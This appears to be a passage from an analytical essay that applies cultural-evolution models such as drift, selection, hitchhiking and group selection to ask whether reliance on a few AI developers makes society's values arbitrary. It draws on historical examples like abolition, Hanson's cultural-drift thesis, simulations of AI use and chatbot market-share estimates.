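A simple calculation for the towns gives the same result. Suppose that each time councils copy a policy, 5 per cent of those copying intolerance end up with tolerance instead, and 1 per cent of those copying tolerance end up with intolerance. Neither policy is more attractive to copy. In the long run, the average share of tolerance is $0.05/(0.05+0.01)$, or about 83 per cent, whether there are a thousand role models or five. With five, all the role models will often hold the same policy, usually tolerance.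 By contrast, a 5 per cent copying advantage barely helped a variant when there were only five role models.

Even if only a few people write AI guidelines, the result won't be a matter of chance if they all tend to reshape values in the same direction. If each reshapes values according to personal taste, the result depends on who writes the guidelines.

McElreath and Henrich describe a model in which several forms of a trait are strongly attractive. Nearly everyone ends up close to one of these forms, and even weak selection then determines which one prevails. Religious policy, for example, might settle into a ban, an official church with toleration for others, or full equality, with little in between. But chance can overcome weak selection in a small population, so shared psychology could limit the outcome to these three policies while chance determines which of them prevails.

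Selection and transformation are hard to distinguish in historical records. Mesoudi objects that the study of English verbs by Newberry and colleagues detected a consistent direction of change, which either process could produce. He makes the same point about portraits, in which direct gaze became more common. Painters may have turned their own sitters' eyes towards the viewer (transformation), or beginners may have preferred to copy painters who already did so (selection). The same doubt applies to the moral trends that Strimling and colleagues found, since people might arrive at a fairer norm without anyone persuading them.

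Violins are a clearer case. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, their sound holes changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which carries sound much better. The changes were small enough to be accidents of manufacture, and makers seem to have copied the instruments that happened to sound better. Two nineteenth-century makers who tried to design improved violins from scientific principles produced worse ones. Few records of values are detailed enough for a similar analysis. *Cultural Selection* (2024) argues that selection isn't necessary to explain how cultural practices come to work well, and recommends explanations that combine selection with attraction.

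### Riding on a winner

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection for a trait only if having it causes greater reproductive success. There can be selection of a trait that has no such effect if it occurs together with one that does. Sober's example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both traits spread, but only the pumping helped. Geneticists call it hitchhiking when a neutral or harmful gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

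*From Toys to Games* describes a toy that Sober used to illustrate the difference. Balls of different sizes and colours fall through a stack of platforms whose holes get narrower towards the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy has selected for size. The winners' colour is arbitrary in the sense that red balls of the same size would have done just as well, but it is not random, because shaking the toy again would produce green again.

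Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that the causal difference exists whether or not anyone can detect it, and that experimenters can often detect it. They can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and compare the results.

A cultural trait can spread because the people who have it also have something more successful, a process called cultural hitchhiking. In *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies*, Ackland, Signitzer and colleagues argue that a useful technology such as farming can carry along any trait that its first users happened to have, including their language. In *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, Carrignon, Crema and colleagues (2024) simulated eight communities of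 foragers and two of farmers, each with its own useless customs. In some runs, farming nearly doubled a community's growth rate. How far the farmers' customs spread depended partly on where couples lived after marriage and whom the newcomers learned from. Carrignon and colleagues add that hitchhiking doesn't require migration, since people who copy a prestigious person may adopt several of that person's traits, including ones unrelated to the prestige.

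Now suppose one AI developer wins most of the market because it has more chips and capital than its rivals, and its model recommends religious tolerance. A thousand towns adopt the model because it is cheap and capable, and they become tolerant by following its recommendations. The developer's staff may have thought carefully about tolerance, but their choice explains only why the model recommends it, not why the towns adopted it. If a rival with the opposite view had owned the chips, the towns would have become intolerant.

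Changing only the values in the developer's model, while keeping its chips and capital the same, would be the equivalent of disabling a gene. If the developer would still have won, its original values were not selected for. Nobody can rerun the whole competition, but a company could offer customers two versions of a model that differ only in values, one more tolerant than the other, and count how many choose each. If customers strongly preferred the more tolerant version, tolerance would explain some of its success.

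The table applies this test to the towns, starting with 500 tolerant and 500 intolerant ones. In the last column, the two values are swapped at the start, so the towns with the silver mines are intolerant.

| How tolerance spread | If history ran again | If the two policies had traded places |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection for tolerance | Tolerance usually wins | Tolerance usually wins |
| Chance | Either wins, with even odds | Either wins, with even odds |
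| Councils consistently soften bans | Tolerance usually wins | Tolerance usually wins |
| Hitchhiking on silver | Tolerance usually wins | Intolerance usually wins |

Concentration makes hitchhiking matter more. Suppose a town's success has nothing to do with its religious policy, and the other towns copy only the most successful ones. If they copy the top hundred, probably about 45 to 55 of those will be tolerant, and neither policy will gain much. If they all copy the most successful town, one policy will disappear. This would look like a lottery among very few role models to somebody who knew the towns' religious policies but not their finances, even though somebody who knew where the silver was could have predicted it.

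A trait that spreads by association with a winner can later lose ground. In the simulations of *Cultural linkage*, a useful variant typically spread to about 90 per cent of the population, and a useless one attached to it often reached a majority. Drift and innovation then made the useless variant less common. Ackland and colleagues also argue that where the farmers' advance stalls, their neighbours may take up farming without the farmers' other customs, which leaves a lasting cultural boundary. Similarly, a rival developer could copy the winner's training methods but put different values into its own model, and a customer might be able to retrain or instruct a model to take another view. A developer's values would keep the advantage they get from its technology only while people can't easily separate the two.

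### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main example of moral change that might not have happened is the abolition of slavery. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) traces the debate behind this example to the historian Eric Williams. Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies had become less profitable and free-market ideas had gained support, but research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century.

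MacAskill relies mostly on the historian Christopher Brown, who emphasises the unusual circumstances after the American Revolution. Talk of liberty during the war had given antislavery a new political importance, and several groups found it useful for their own purposes. Evangelicals, for instance, wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their denominational identity. MacAskill puts more weight on the choices of individual activists. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire from 1833.

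In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown called these changes "very unlikely" given how the world looked in the eighteenth century, though he said nobody can prove it. He knew of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

Functional accounts explain values by the way people live. The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that how a society gets its energy largely determines which values work for it. Farming societies did well with hierarchy and forced labour, whereas societies that burn fossil fuels do better with free workers and more equality. If so, industrialisation would have ended slavery eventually, even without the Quakers' campaign against it.

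Brown's evidence counts against a simple economic explanation of abolition. The richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and he thinks British slavery could have continued to prosper. He also points out that owners used enslaved people for sex and as soldiers, servants and officials, so machines that replaced field labour would not have removed every reason to own them. But he accepts that abolition and the Industrial Revolution happened at about the same time, and thinks historians have more to learn about the connection. If he had to defend an economic explanation, he would look to the middle classes, who had become rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves.

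A summary of the interview by 80,000 Hours argues that a lasting campaign to ban slavery started only once in history, which suggests that the campaign wasn't inevitable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because industrialisation also started only once, at roughly the same time and in the same country, so a functional account would also predict a single start. And once abolition had spread around the world, no legal slavery remained for a second, independent movement to oppose.

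Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, accuses MacAskill of explaining the end of slavery by moral change while neglecting revolution, war, the payments governments made to slaveowners, and the many cultures that did without slavery. These objections show that abolition involved more than persuasion, but not that it was inevitable, since either side can win a war.

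An outcome is contingent if it could have turned out differently, and chance in copying is only one possible reason. The activists were trying to change a norm, which is deliberate choice. In Haiti and the United States, force ended slavery. Antislavery also spread because Britain used its powerful navy to suppress other countries' slave trading after 1807. Britain had not acquired that navy by opposing slavery, so this part looks like hitchhiking. Nobody has shown that drift in the geneticist's sense contributed much to abolition.

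Recent moral trends are even harder to explain by drift. Strimling and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changes in opinion on 27 moral issues followed almost the same pattern in the United States and the United Kingdom over half a century. If opinion in each country had drifted independently, they would have moved in the same direction on only about half of the issues. Each country follows the other's news and entertainment, so both could have shared a chance change, but the global results make that less likely. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. Ordinary people could still have persuaded one another, and wealth or a new way of life could also have changed them all in the same direction.

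### Revising premise 2

According to Premise 2, selection on values is too weak to compensate for a small number of sources. This is probably not true of every value. When nearly all the arguments from harm, fairness and liberty favour one side, that side may have a large enough advantage to win even among a handful of role models. Religious tolerance may be an example.

Survival by chance is more plausible when values are evenly matched. Jailing a first-time thief protects future victims, and forgiving one spares the thief, so both sides can appeal to harm as well as to fairness. If the arguments balance, one value's advantage over the other, $a$, is close to zero, and any remaining advantage comes from results that councils may not see for years. Many important disagreements are about how to weigh two things that nearly everyone values, and selection could easily be too weak to settle them.

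Even where it is, the surviving values need not be chance survivors, because the people who pass them on may reshape them. A better version of the first two premises is:

1. When many people and institutions copy their values from few independent sources, the values that those sources start with largely determine which values survive, unless selection for particular values is strong or people consistently reshape values in the same direction.
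2. For many important values, neither exception applies.

Premises 3 to 5 stay the same. In the conclusion, a value's survival is arbitrary if a rival value would have survived just as well in its place. This covers chance and hitchhiking, but excludes values that win because of their own effects or appeal and values that people would have reached from any starting point.

The revised argument no longer assumes, implausibly, that developers pick values at random. Developers can choose every word of their guidelines with care, and the values that govern a thousand towns will still be arbitrary if chips determined whose guidelines the towns got. But the argument's defenders must now show that a developer's values make little difference to its commercial success. If customers regularly abandon models whose values they dislike, selection for values is stronger than premise 2 allows, although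 it will favour the values customers like.

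## Selection between cultures and the effect of a single world culture

An individual customer who dislikes a model's values can switch to another model. Individuals can't test every value this way, because some norms work only when most of a community follows them. To test those norms, people need to compare several communities with different norms.

### Norms that no family can test alone

Suppose families in the thousand towns have always avenged thefts themselves. It would be better to leave thieves to a town court, which would make them repay their victims without starting a feud. But a family that gives up revenge while its neighbours don't becomes the safest target in town for thieves. It will probably go back to revenge long before anyone can see how a town with a court would fare.

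Let $p$ be the share of families in one town that accept the court, and suppose that accepting it gives a norm the copying advantage

$$s(p) = 0.5p - 0.2.$$

The first family to accept the court is at a 20 per cent disadvantage, while the last has a 30 per cent advantage. The two norms do equally well at $p = 0.4$. Selection within the town eliminates the court below that share and revenge above it.

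Chance can carry a small town past 40 per cent. With this changing advantage in place of a constant $s$, Kimura's derivation gives the chance that the court takes over the town as

$$u(p) = \frac{\int_0^p e^{-N_e(0.5x^2 - 0.4x)}\,dx}{\int_0^1 e^{-N_e(0.5x^2 - 0.4x)}\,dx}.$$

If a town's effective number of families is ten, a single family that accepts the court has roughly an 8 per cent chance of converting the town. With 100 families the chance is about one in 60,000, and with 1,000 it is negligible. So if one family tried the court in each of a thousand ten-family towns, about 80 towns would end up with courts, and the others could observe the results. If each town had 100 families instead, probably none would end up with a court. Ten-family towns also lose good norms by chance, though less often. If such a town already has a court, one family that returns to revenge has about a 3 per cent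 chance of converting the rest.

Communities demand uniformity at different scales. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, Hanson gives the example of payment for organs, which he says only Iran permits. Someone elsewhere who thinks it a good idea can't try it on their own. However well the Iranian arrangement works, it can spread only if another whole country adopts it.

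### How groups can select norms

Cultural group selection occurs when some groups last longer, grow more or are imitated more than others because of their norms. For example, a town with a court may lose fewer people to feuds, attract families who are tired of revenge, or impress its neighbours enough that they set up courts too.

This kind of selection can even favour a norm that always costs its followers something, such as serving on an unpaid night watch. Let $C$ be what a watchman loses compared with neighbours who stay in bed. Let $B$ be how much better a town does on average if everyone serves than if nobody does. Selection between towns acts only on differences between towns, which make up a share $F_{ST}$ of the total variance, and selection within towns acts on the rest. The norm spreads if $B F_{ST} > C(1 - F_{ST})$, or

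$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{1 - F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}.$$

The benefit must be nine times the cost at a value of 0.10 and four times the cost at 0.20, the range estimated for countries. At 0.01, it must be 99 times the cost.

The main objection is that migration and imitation erase the differences between groups. Suppose that each town has an effective size $N$ and that a fraction $m$ of its role models in each round are newcomers who keep their old norms. Drift makes the towns differ and newcomers make them alike. According to a standard result in population genetics, the two balance at about $F_{ST} = 1/(1 + 2Nm)$. The condition above then becomes

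$$\frac{B}{C} > 2Nm.$$

The ratio of benefit to cost must therefore exceed twice the number of newcomers per round. That is easy with one newcomer, but with fifty the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost. This is why most biologists doubt that selection between large groups has shaped human genes.

Immigrants can't change their genes, but they often adopt local customs, and neighbours may punish those who don't. Children also prefer some teachers to others, and in one experiment preschoolers chose those who shared their accent. Only newcomers who keep their old norms and pass them on count towards $Nm$, and there may be few of them. Survey data support this argument, showing that cultural differences between neighbouring countries are about ten times as large as genetic ones.

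Good evidence shows that groups compete and that norms affect how they do. Among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, an average cattle raid includes 315 men, most not close relatives, and peers punish cowards. Raiders approve of stealing from other ethnic groups but condemn raids on other Turkana, even when their own territory would gain. This norm benefits the whole ethnic group of about a million people, not just a warrior's family or district.

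It is harder to show that a norm spread because it helped its group. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated in 1995 how often groups in Papua New Guinea died out or lost their identity after defeat. At those rates, a beneficial norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region. Group extinction could therefore spread beneficial norms, but the estimate doesn't show that any particular norm spread that way. A conquering group also brings along norms that had nothing to do with its victory, so any norm that spread through conquest may have been hitchhiking.

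Imitation is faster than conquest and much less bloody. In the nineteenth century, German provinces paid for university chemists, whose students helped dye companies set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms dominated the world market, and after the Second World War British and American organisations copied their methods on a large scale. But imitation, conquest and migration towards successful places all make groups more alike. Cultural group selection therefore uses up the variety it depends on, and can continue only if something keeps producing new differences.

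### Hanson's thesis

Hanson argues that this process has broken down. He pictures cultures as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures in one part of the space, the adaptive region, grow and produce descendants, while those outside it shrink and disappear. The region moves as conditions change, and the points also drift on their own. Selection keeps the cloud near the region only if enough points are already in or near it and those outside do much worse.

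Four things therefore matter, and Hanson says in *Our Big Oops* and the interview that all four have changed for the worse since about 1700.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | One dominant elite culture, or perhaps ten cultures on a generous count |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures rarely die, and differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
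| Change in conditions | World population doubled in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Change within cultures | Slow and mostly unnoticed | Activists and youth movements seek it |

The loss of variety happened in two stages. Nation states first imposed a common language, religion and market on their peasants, which left a few hundred national cultures. In the past century, the elites of those nations became more and more alike. Hanson grants that people still differ in food, clothes, holidays and favourite films, but he considers this variety shallow because it hardly affects how they marry, raise children, work or govern themselves. Fans of rival fantasy series, for example, live much the same lives, so their cultures will grow or shrink together.

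Hanson's worry is about deep norms, which communities enforce on everyone. It doesn't apply to things that individuals and firms can vary on their own, such as software and business methods, because a large integrated world is very good at improving those.

He supports his thesis with two analogies. He says that small, fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rivers have contributed more of today's species than large, uniform ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. In both cases he infers that selection between units matters more than improvement inside them. Asked how large the effect is in biology, he called it substantial but gave no figure. Reefs and fragmented industries differ from other habitats and industries in many other ways, so the analogies make his thesis plausible but don't provide much evidence for it.

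The historical comparison is rough too. Peasants in thousands of villages shared a religion, and a church often told them whom they could marry, so there were fewer independent cultures in 1700 than villages. Hanson allows for exceptions such as Christianity. The decline in the number of independent cultures since then was probably still large. By the Papuan estimate, selection between cultures takes 500 to 1,000 years, so it might have kept up with conditions that changed over a thousand years, but not with conditions that change every twenty.

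He argues that activists rarely choose their causes by asking what would help a society last, so the changes they make are close to random with respect to adaptation. But those changes can still be predictable in other ways. Strimling and colleagues found that arguments from harm, fairness and liberty push moral opinion in a consistent direction. If persuasive norms often make a culture shrink, then selection for persuasive norms conflicts with selection for cultures that last, and the shrinking need not be due to chance.

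### Few cultures and few role models

A single culture with billions of members could have a very large effective population size. If its members learn from many independent sources, there is little sampling drift, and a norm that is only slightly more persuasive than the alternatives will usually replace them. But selection between cultures would be impossible, because there would be only one culture.

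Kimura's product gives a rough idea of what happens as cultures merge, if we treat whole cultures as the units that copy or replace one another. Suppose a norm gives its culture an advantage of 0.1 per cent per round. With 200,000 independent cultures, the product is 200, and selection easily outweighs chance. With 200 nations, it is 0.2, and chance dominates. With ten cultures, the advantage would have to be 10 per cent for the product to reach 1. Hanson thinks the advantages have shrunk as well, which would make the product smaller still.

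| Arrangement | Sampling drift inside a culture | Selection between cultures |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand isolated towns, ten role models in each | Strong | Possible |
| One culture with 10,000 role models | Weak | Impossible |
| One culture with five role models | Very strong | Impossible |

Hanson describes something like the second arrangement, but the argument about AI concerns the third, so his evidence doesn't establish premise 1. It bears only partly on premise 2, because a value that loses the benefit of selection between cultures can still be selected for within one culture through arguments and visible results. People in the third arrangement would lack both protections. A bad norm could take hold by accident, and there would be no other culture where people could see that life is better without it.

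A world with few AI systems can also have many cultures. If the thousand towns used one model but each told it to apply local law, their norms could remain different. A hundred models with different outlooks would not restore selection between cultures if a single world law set the punishment for theft.

### Falling fertility

Hanson's main example is the worldwide fall in birth rates. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes a judgement that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility", meaning people have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. Hanson attributes the fall to about half a dozen cultural trends, including the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention and the custom of having children later.

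Hanson found it puzzling that so many trends pushed in the same direction. If six norms had drifted independently, the chance that all six would lower fertility is about 1 in 64. A common cause is more likely. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) presents research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and more expensive to have a third. If that is right, small families are a response to new conditions, and a hundred thousand separate cultures facing the same conditions might mostly have responded in the same way. Hanson's best answer is that a few would have kept having larger families, and would have grown.

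The Amish and the Haredim are examples of such cultures. According to Hanson, the Amish, a Christian group in North America, have about 400,000 members and have doubled every twenty years for more than a century. The Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, grow at a similar rate. If the Amish kept growing at this rate, they would reach eight billion in about 285 years. Hanson calls such a projection straightforward and compares these groups with the early Christians, who by his account doubled just as fast for three centuries and then took over the Roman Empire.

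The interviewer, Ivan, objects that people leave strict communities, and that a low-fertility culture might keep recruiting them indefinitely. That depends on how many leave. Suppose a sect doubles each generation before anyone leaves, while the mainstream shrinks by a quarter. If half of the sect's children join the mainstream, the sect stays the same size and the mainstream settles at four times that size, remaining the majority permanently despite having too few children to replace itself. If only one in ten leaves, the sect grows by 80 per cent per generation and eventually makes up about 84 per cent of the population. Hanson replies that a rich and attractive mainstream can draw people away, but that a shrinking one will lose its appeal. That is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend on how future Amish teenagers will feel about the outside world, which nobody can extrapolate from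 a growth rate.

The example also shows that "adaptive" has more than one meaning. People who hold the small-family norm have fewer descendants, but the norm has spread very successfully because unrelated people can copy it. A norm can therefore spread even as its holders' family lines die out. Neither kind of success means that the norm is good for anyone. *Our Big Oops* uses "adaptive" to mean whatever keeps lineages going, on the ground that anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants must first have some. People who want open inquiry to survive, but don't care whose descendants practise it, could accept a culture that survives by recruiting outsiders.

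Some of the changes may also be improvements. Hanson suggests that wealth is returning people to a forager style of life, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, domination and religion, and fewer children. Many people would welcome most of that list. Hanson himself fears that the next civilisation will discard democracy, gender equality and open inquiry. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer's essay, finds something circular in his wanting to save parts of his culture from being selected away while blaming the culture's troubles on weak selection. The two positions can be consistent if he wants stronger selection on everything except the few values he would attach to a more durable culture, but then selection doesn't justify those values.

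The predicted collapse is the weakest part of the thesis. Hanson expects innovation to nearly stop as the population and economy shrink. The essay quotes Boyd's view that science now depends much less on population than village crafts did, because specialised institutions produce so much of it. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research. He concedes that cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. The essay calls this doubt very pessimistic, and progress in AI since then has made it more so. But continued innovation wouldn't by itself correct harmful norms, so the thesis about norms could hold even if the predicted collapse never happens.

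### Variety inside the world culture

Global elites may be less uniform than the people Hanson meets. The $F_{ST}$ estimates for countries show that national values still differ, and most variation in values is within countries. Another working paper called *Cultural Evolution* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) used folklore, music, images of common concepts and surveys of values to measure diversity within societies. It reports that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are still more diverse today, although shared norms and a common environment have made their members more alike.

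Such variety gives people arguments to consider and alternatives to try, and selection within the culture can act on it. But it doesn't help much with norms that everyone must share. A city where 30 per cent of families would prefer a court to revenge is more diverse than one where no family would, but both cities have feuds.

Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that too much selection causes uniformity, which seems to contradict Hanson. In Tan's account, competition makes people and organisations pursue proxies, which are easier to track than the goals they stand in for, and modern technology intensifies this. Whatever scores well spreads and the rest disappears, including variety that people may need later. Both accounts could be true at different levels, with intense selection for things that are easy to count and hardly any among the rules people compete under. For example, universities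 may compete fiercely for citations while no society tests whether it should organise research around citations.

### When everyone copies the best AI user

The two levels can conflict over the use of AI, as in the simulations Zhong and colleagues based on Henrich's model. Heavy users let AI do most of their work, while light users take only suggestions from it.

In the setting where light users overtake heavy users after 18 generations, light use reduces copying error by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while heavy use reduces both by 50 per cent. With the baseline values in the paper's supplement, a person without AI ends up on average 0.71 units of skill below the role model, a light user 0.53 and a heavy user 0.36. People who compare results with an acquaintance therefore tend to copy heavy use, which is why it wins in a well-mixed population.

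The cost of heavy use falls on everyone, because the whole next generation can copy the rare learner who surpasses the role model, whether or not they helped to produce the variation. Let $d_\alpha$ and $d_\beta$ be the additional fractions by which heavy use reduces error and spread, compared with light use. In separate populations that each stick to one habit, light use gives faster progress if

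$$\frac{d_\beta}{d_\alpha} > \frac{\alpha}{\beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)}.$$

Here the left side is $0.45/0.30 = 1.5$, and the right side is about 0.27 for a thousand people. Skill then grows about twice as fast with light use as with heavy use. The delay of 18 generations is specific to this simulation, in which only 10 per cent of people use AI at the start. For very hard skills, with a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ above about 11, heavy use is better according to the formula, because accuracy then matters more than variety. The formula also implies that heavy use does relatively more damage in large populations. The supplement states the opposite at one point, but the simulations agree with the formula.

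Zhong and colleagues tested whether selection between groups could preserve light AI use by dividing 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began with no AI users, one with a few light users, and one with a few heavy users. People learned the skill only from their own group but could copy AI habits from outsiders. A habit could therefore spread because members of a more skilled group had it, without any group having to die out.

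Light use won in the worked example, where in-group learning was 0.85. At that setting, 85 per cent of encounters were reserved for a person's own group and the rest could be with anyone, so about one encounter in ten was with an outsider. In a wider sweep of 100 runs, light use spread reliably only when in-group learning was above 0.9, when at most about one encounter in fifteen was with an outsider. Below that, light use sometimes rose by luck before heavy users displaced it. The example is a single run with different settings, so it doesn't refute the 0.9 threshold, but neither figure should guide policy.

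The settings printed for the example give both kinds of use the same reduction in copying error, although the model defines heavy use as reducing it more. With those numbers, heavy users would do slightly worse on average and could hardly take over a mixed population, yet the paper reports that they do. The identical values are probably a misprint.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor Henrich's has strong empirical support. Their model contains only one general AI system and holds AI's effects constant, although developers might respond to uniform results by making AI models more varied. It also doesn't distinguish between what people learn from others and what they work out themselves. People using AI might go through generations of learning so quickly that they reach a very high level before progress stalls. The paper recommends more diverse AI models and firmer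 boundaries between organisations, but its simulations tested only the boundaries.

Under the model, letting every judge in the thousand towns use AI in whatever way produces the best verdicts this year could be dangerous. A town that required its judges to reason for themselves might do worse at first and better later, but its judges would envy their colleagues elsewhere. This comparison holds only if people agree on what a better verdict is.

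### Partial isolation

Boundaries that are too strong would also stop good ideas from spreading. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) tested a compromise in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. Players combined ingredients to make a virtual remedy, and could follow different lines of recipes. In fully connected groups, players could learn from everyone else and soon abandoned their own line for whichever was doing best. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more lines going. When later contact brought these lines together, players produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

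The result depends on the task. The best remedies combined discoveries from separate lines, so a group that had abandoned one of those lines could not reach them. If a single line had led all the way to the best remedy, separation would only have slowed people down. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), a review of research on collective learning, attributes faster innovation to larger, more diverse and "more optimally interconnected" networks, which are not the same as the most connected ones. Applying the result to values is harder because people can dispute which values are better, whereas nobody could dispute the scores the computer gave the remedies.

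Sewall Wright proposed a similar idea for genes in the early 1930s, which he called the shifting balance. He imagined a landscape where height represents fitness, and a population on a low peak must cross a valley to reach a higher one. Selection alone won't take it across, because the first steps lower its fitness. Wright supposed that the species was divided into small, partly isolated populations. One of them may cross the valley by genetic drift. Selection then carries it up the higher peak, and its migrants spread the better combination of genes to the other populations.

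The court norm follows the same pattern. Revenge is the low peak, the court is the high one, and a town is in the valley when fewer than 40 per cent of its families support the court. Drift helps only because there are many towns and they can learn from the one that gets across. If the whole world takes its norms from five AI systems, chance may carry it across a valley in either direction, and no town will remain on the other side for comparison.

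Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli argued in 1997 that almost no examples in nature require Wright's theory, and that ordinary selection explains most adaptation. They also doubted that his stages fit together, because populations would have to be isolated enough to drift apart but connected enough for the most successful one to spread. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended Wright the following year, citing experiments in which selection between groups of flour beetles worked well. Scientists imposed the selection in those experiments, so they don't show how often it occurs in nature.

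The last stage may be easier for cultures than for genes. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 2002 model that a norm which benefits groups can spread quickly when people imitate more successful neighbours, without whole groups having to die out. People also don't have to rely on drift to cross the valley. If a council persuades most families to accept a court on the same day, no family has to be the only one to give up revenge. But the families will want some evidence that courts work, and the most convincing evidence would be another town that already has one.

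## How many independent sources of values AI leaves

If towns all take their norms from AI, they will stay different from one another only if their AI advisers differ. Premise 3 is that AI leaves few independent sources of values. Checking this requires counting developers, weighted by how much people use each one, and measuring how similar their models are, because developers whose models share an outlook count as one source.

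### How people divide their use

The three leading chatbots in most independent estimates are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Meta and xAI make well-known rivals, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also make capable models. By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

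Estimates of how concentrated AI use is depend on what is counted. Digital Applied (2026) gives the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of each assistant's share of users. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives shares of web visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives shares of website and app sessions. The last column of the table applies the formula for unequally popular role models, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

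| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| Sessions, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 1.5 |

Someone who has three chatbots counts as a user of all three, even if nearly all their questions go to one. This probably explains part of the difference between the first row and the last. Session counts are a better guide to influence than user counts, although many sessions have nothing to do with values.

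By some measures the market has become much less concentrated. Fortune (2026) reports estimates that ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year or so later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent and that of Grok, xAI's chatbot, from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. A developer's position can evidently change within a year. The effective number rose from about two to slightly more than three, which is still very small.

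All these figures describe consumers, but the argument is mainly about institutions. A town council may buy software that runs on a developer's model without anyone opening a chatbot. The session count also leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and includes only one Chinese service.

### The documents that set model values

Some developers write down what they want their models to value. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing of the January 2026 version. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. In China, interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so a single rule binds many developers.

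These documents give a few people an unusual kind of influence. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both based in San Francisco, and their staff read much of the same research. But under both documents, models should be even-handed on contested political questions. A model that explains the cases for jail and for forgiveness and leaves the decision to the council passes on less of its outlook than one that recommends either.

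The documents only partly explain a model's values, because models also learn from enormous collections of text, example answers and people's ratings. Developers with different guidelines may therefore end up with similar models, so counting documents could overstate the number of independent sources.

### Counting sources that agree

In a hypothetical market, five developers have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of all use. The squares of these shares add up to 0.265, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of about 3.8. This would be the right count of independent sources of values if the five models had nothing in common.

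Now suppose that the models' answers are correlated. Let each answer vary around a common average with a variance of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two. The average of $n$ such answers has a variance of $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, while the average of $n$ independent answers would have a variance of $1/n$. The $n$ correlated sources therefore carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

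independent ones. With five equally weighted sources and a correlation of 0.7, which is also invented, the result is about 1.3. More developers would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/r$, or about 1.4.

A similar calculation works for the Wright-Fisher model. Let $r$ now be the chance that two developers' models took their answer from the same place, such as a widely copied text. Two random towns share a source if they use the same developer (probability 0.265) or if they use different developers whose models took the answer from the same place (probability $0.735 \times 0.7$). The total is 0.78, so $N_e$ is again about 1.3.

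Researchers have measured correlations of this kind on questions that have a right answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same formula, panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tasks.

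Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce correlated errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini.

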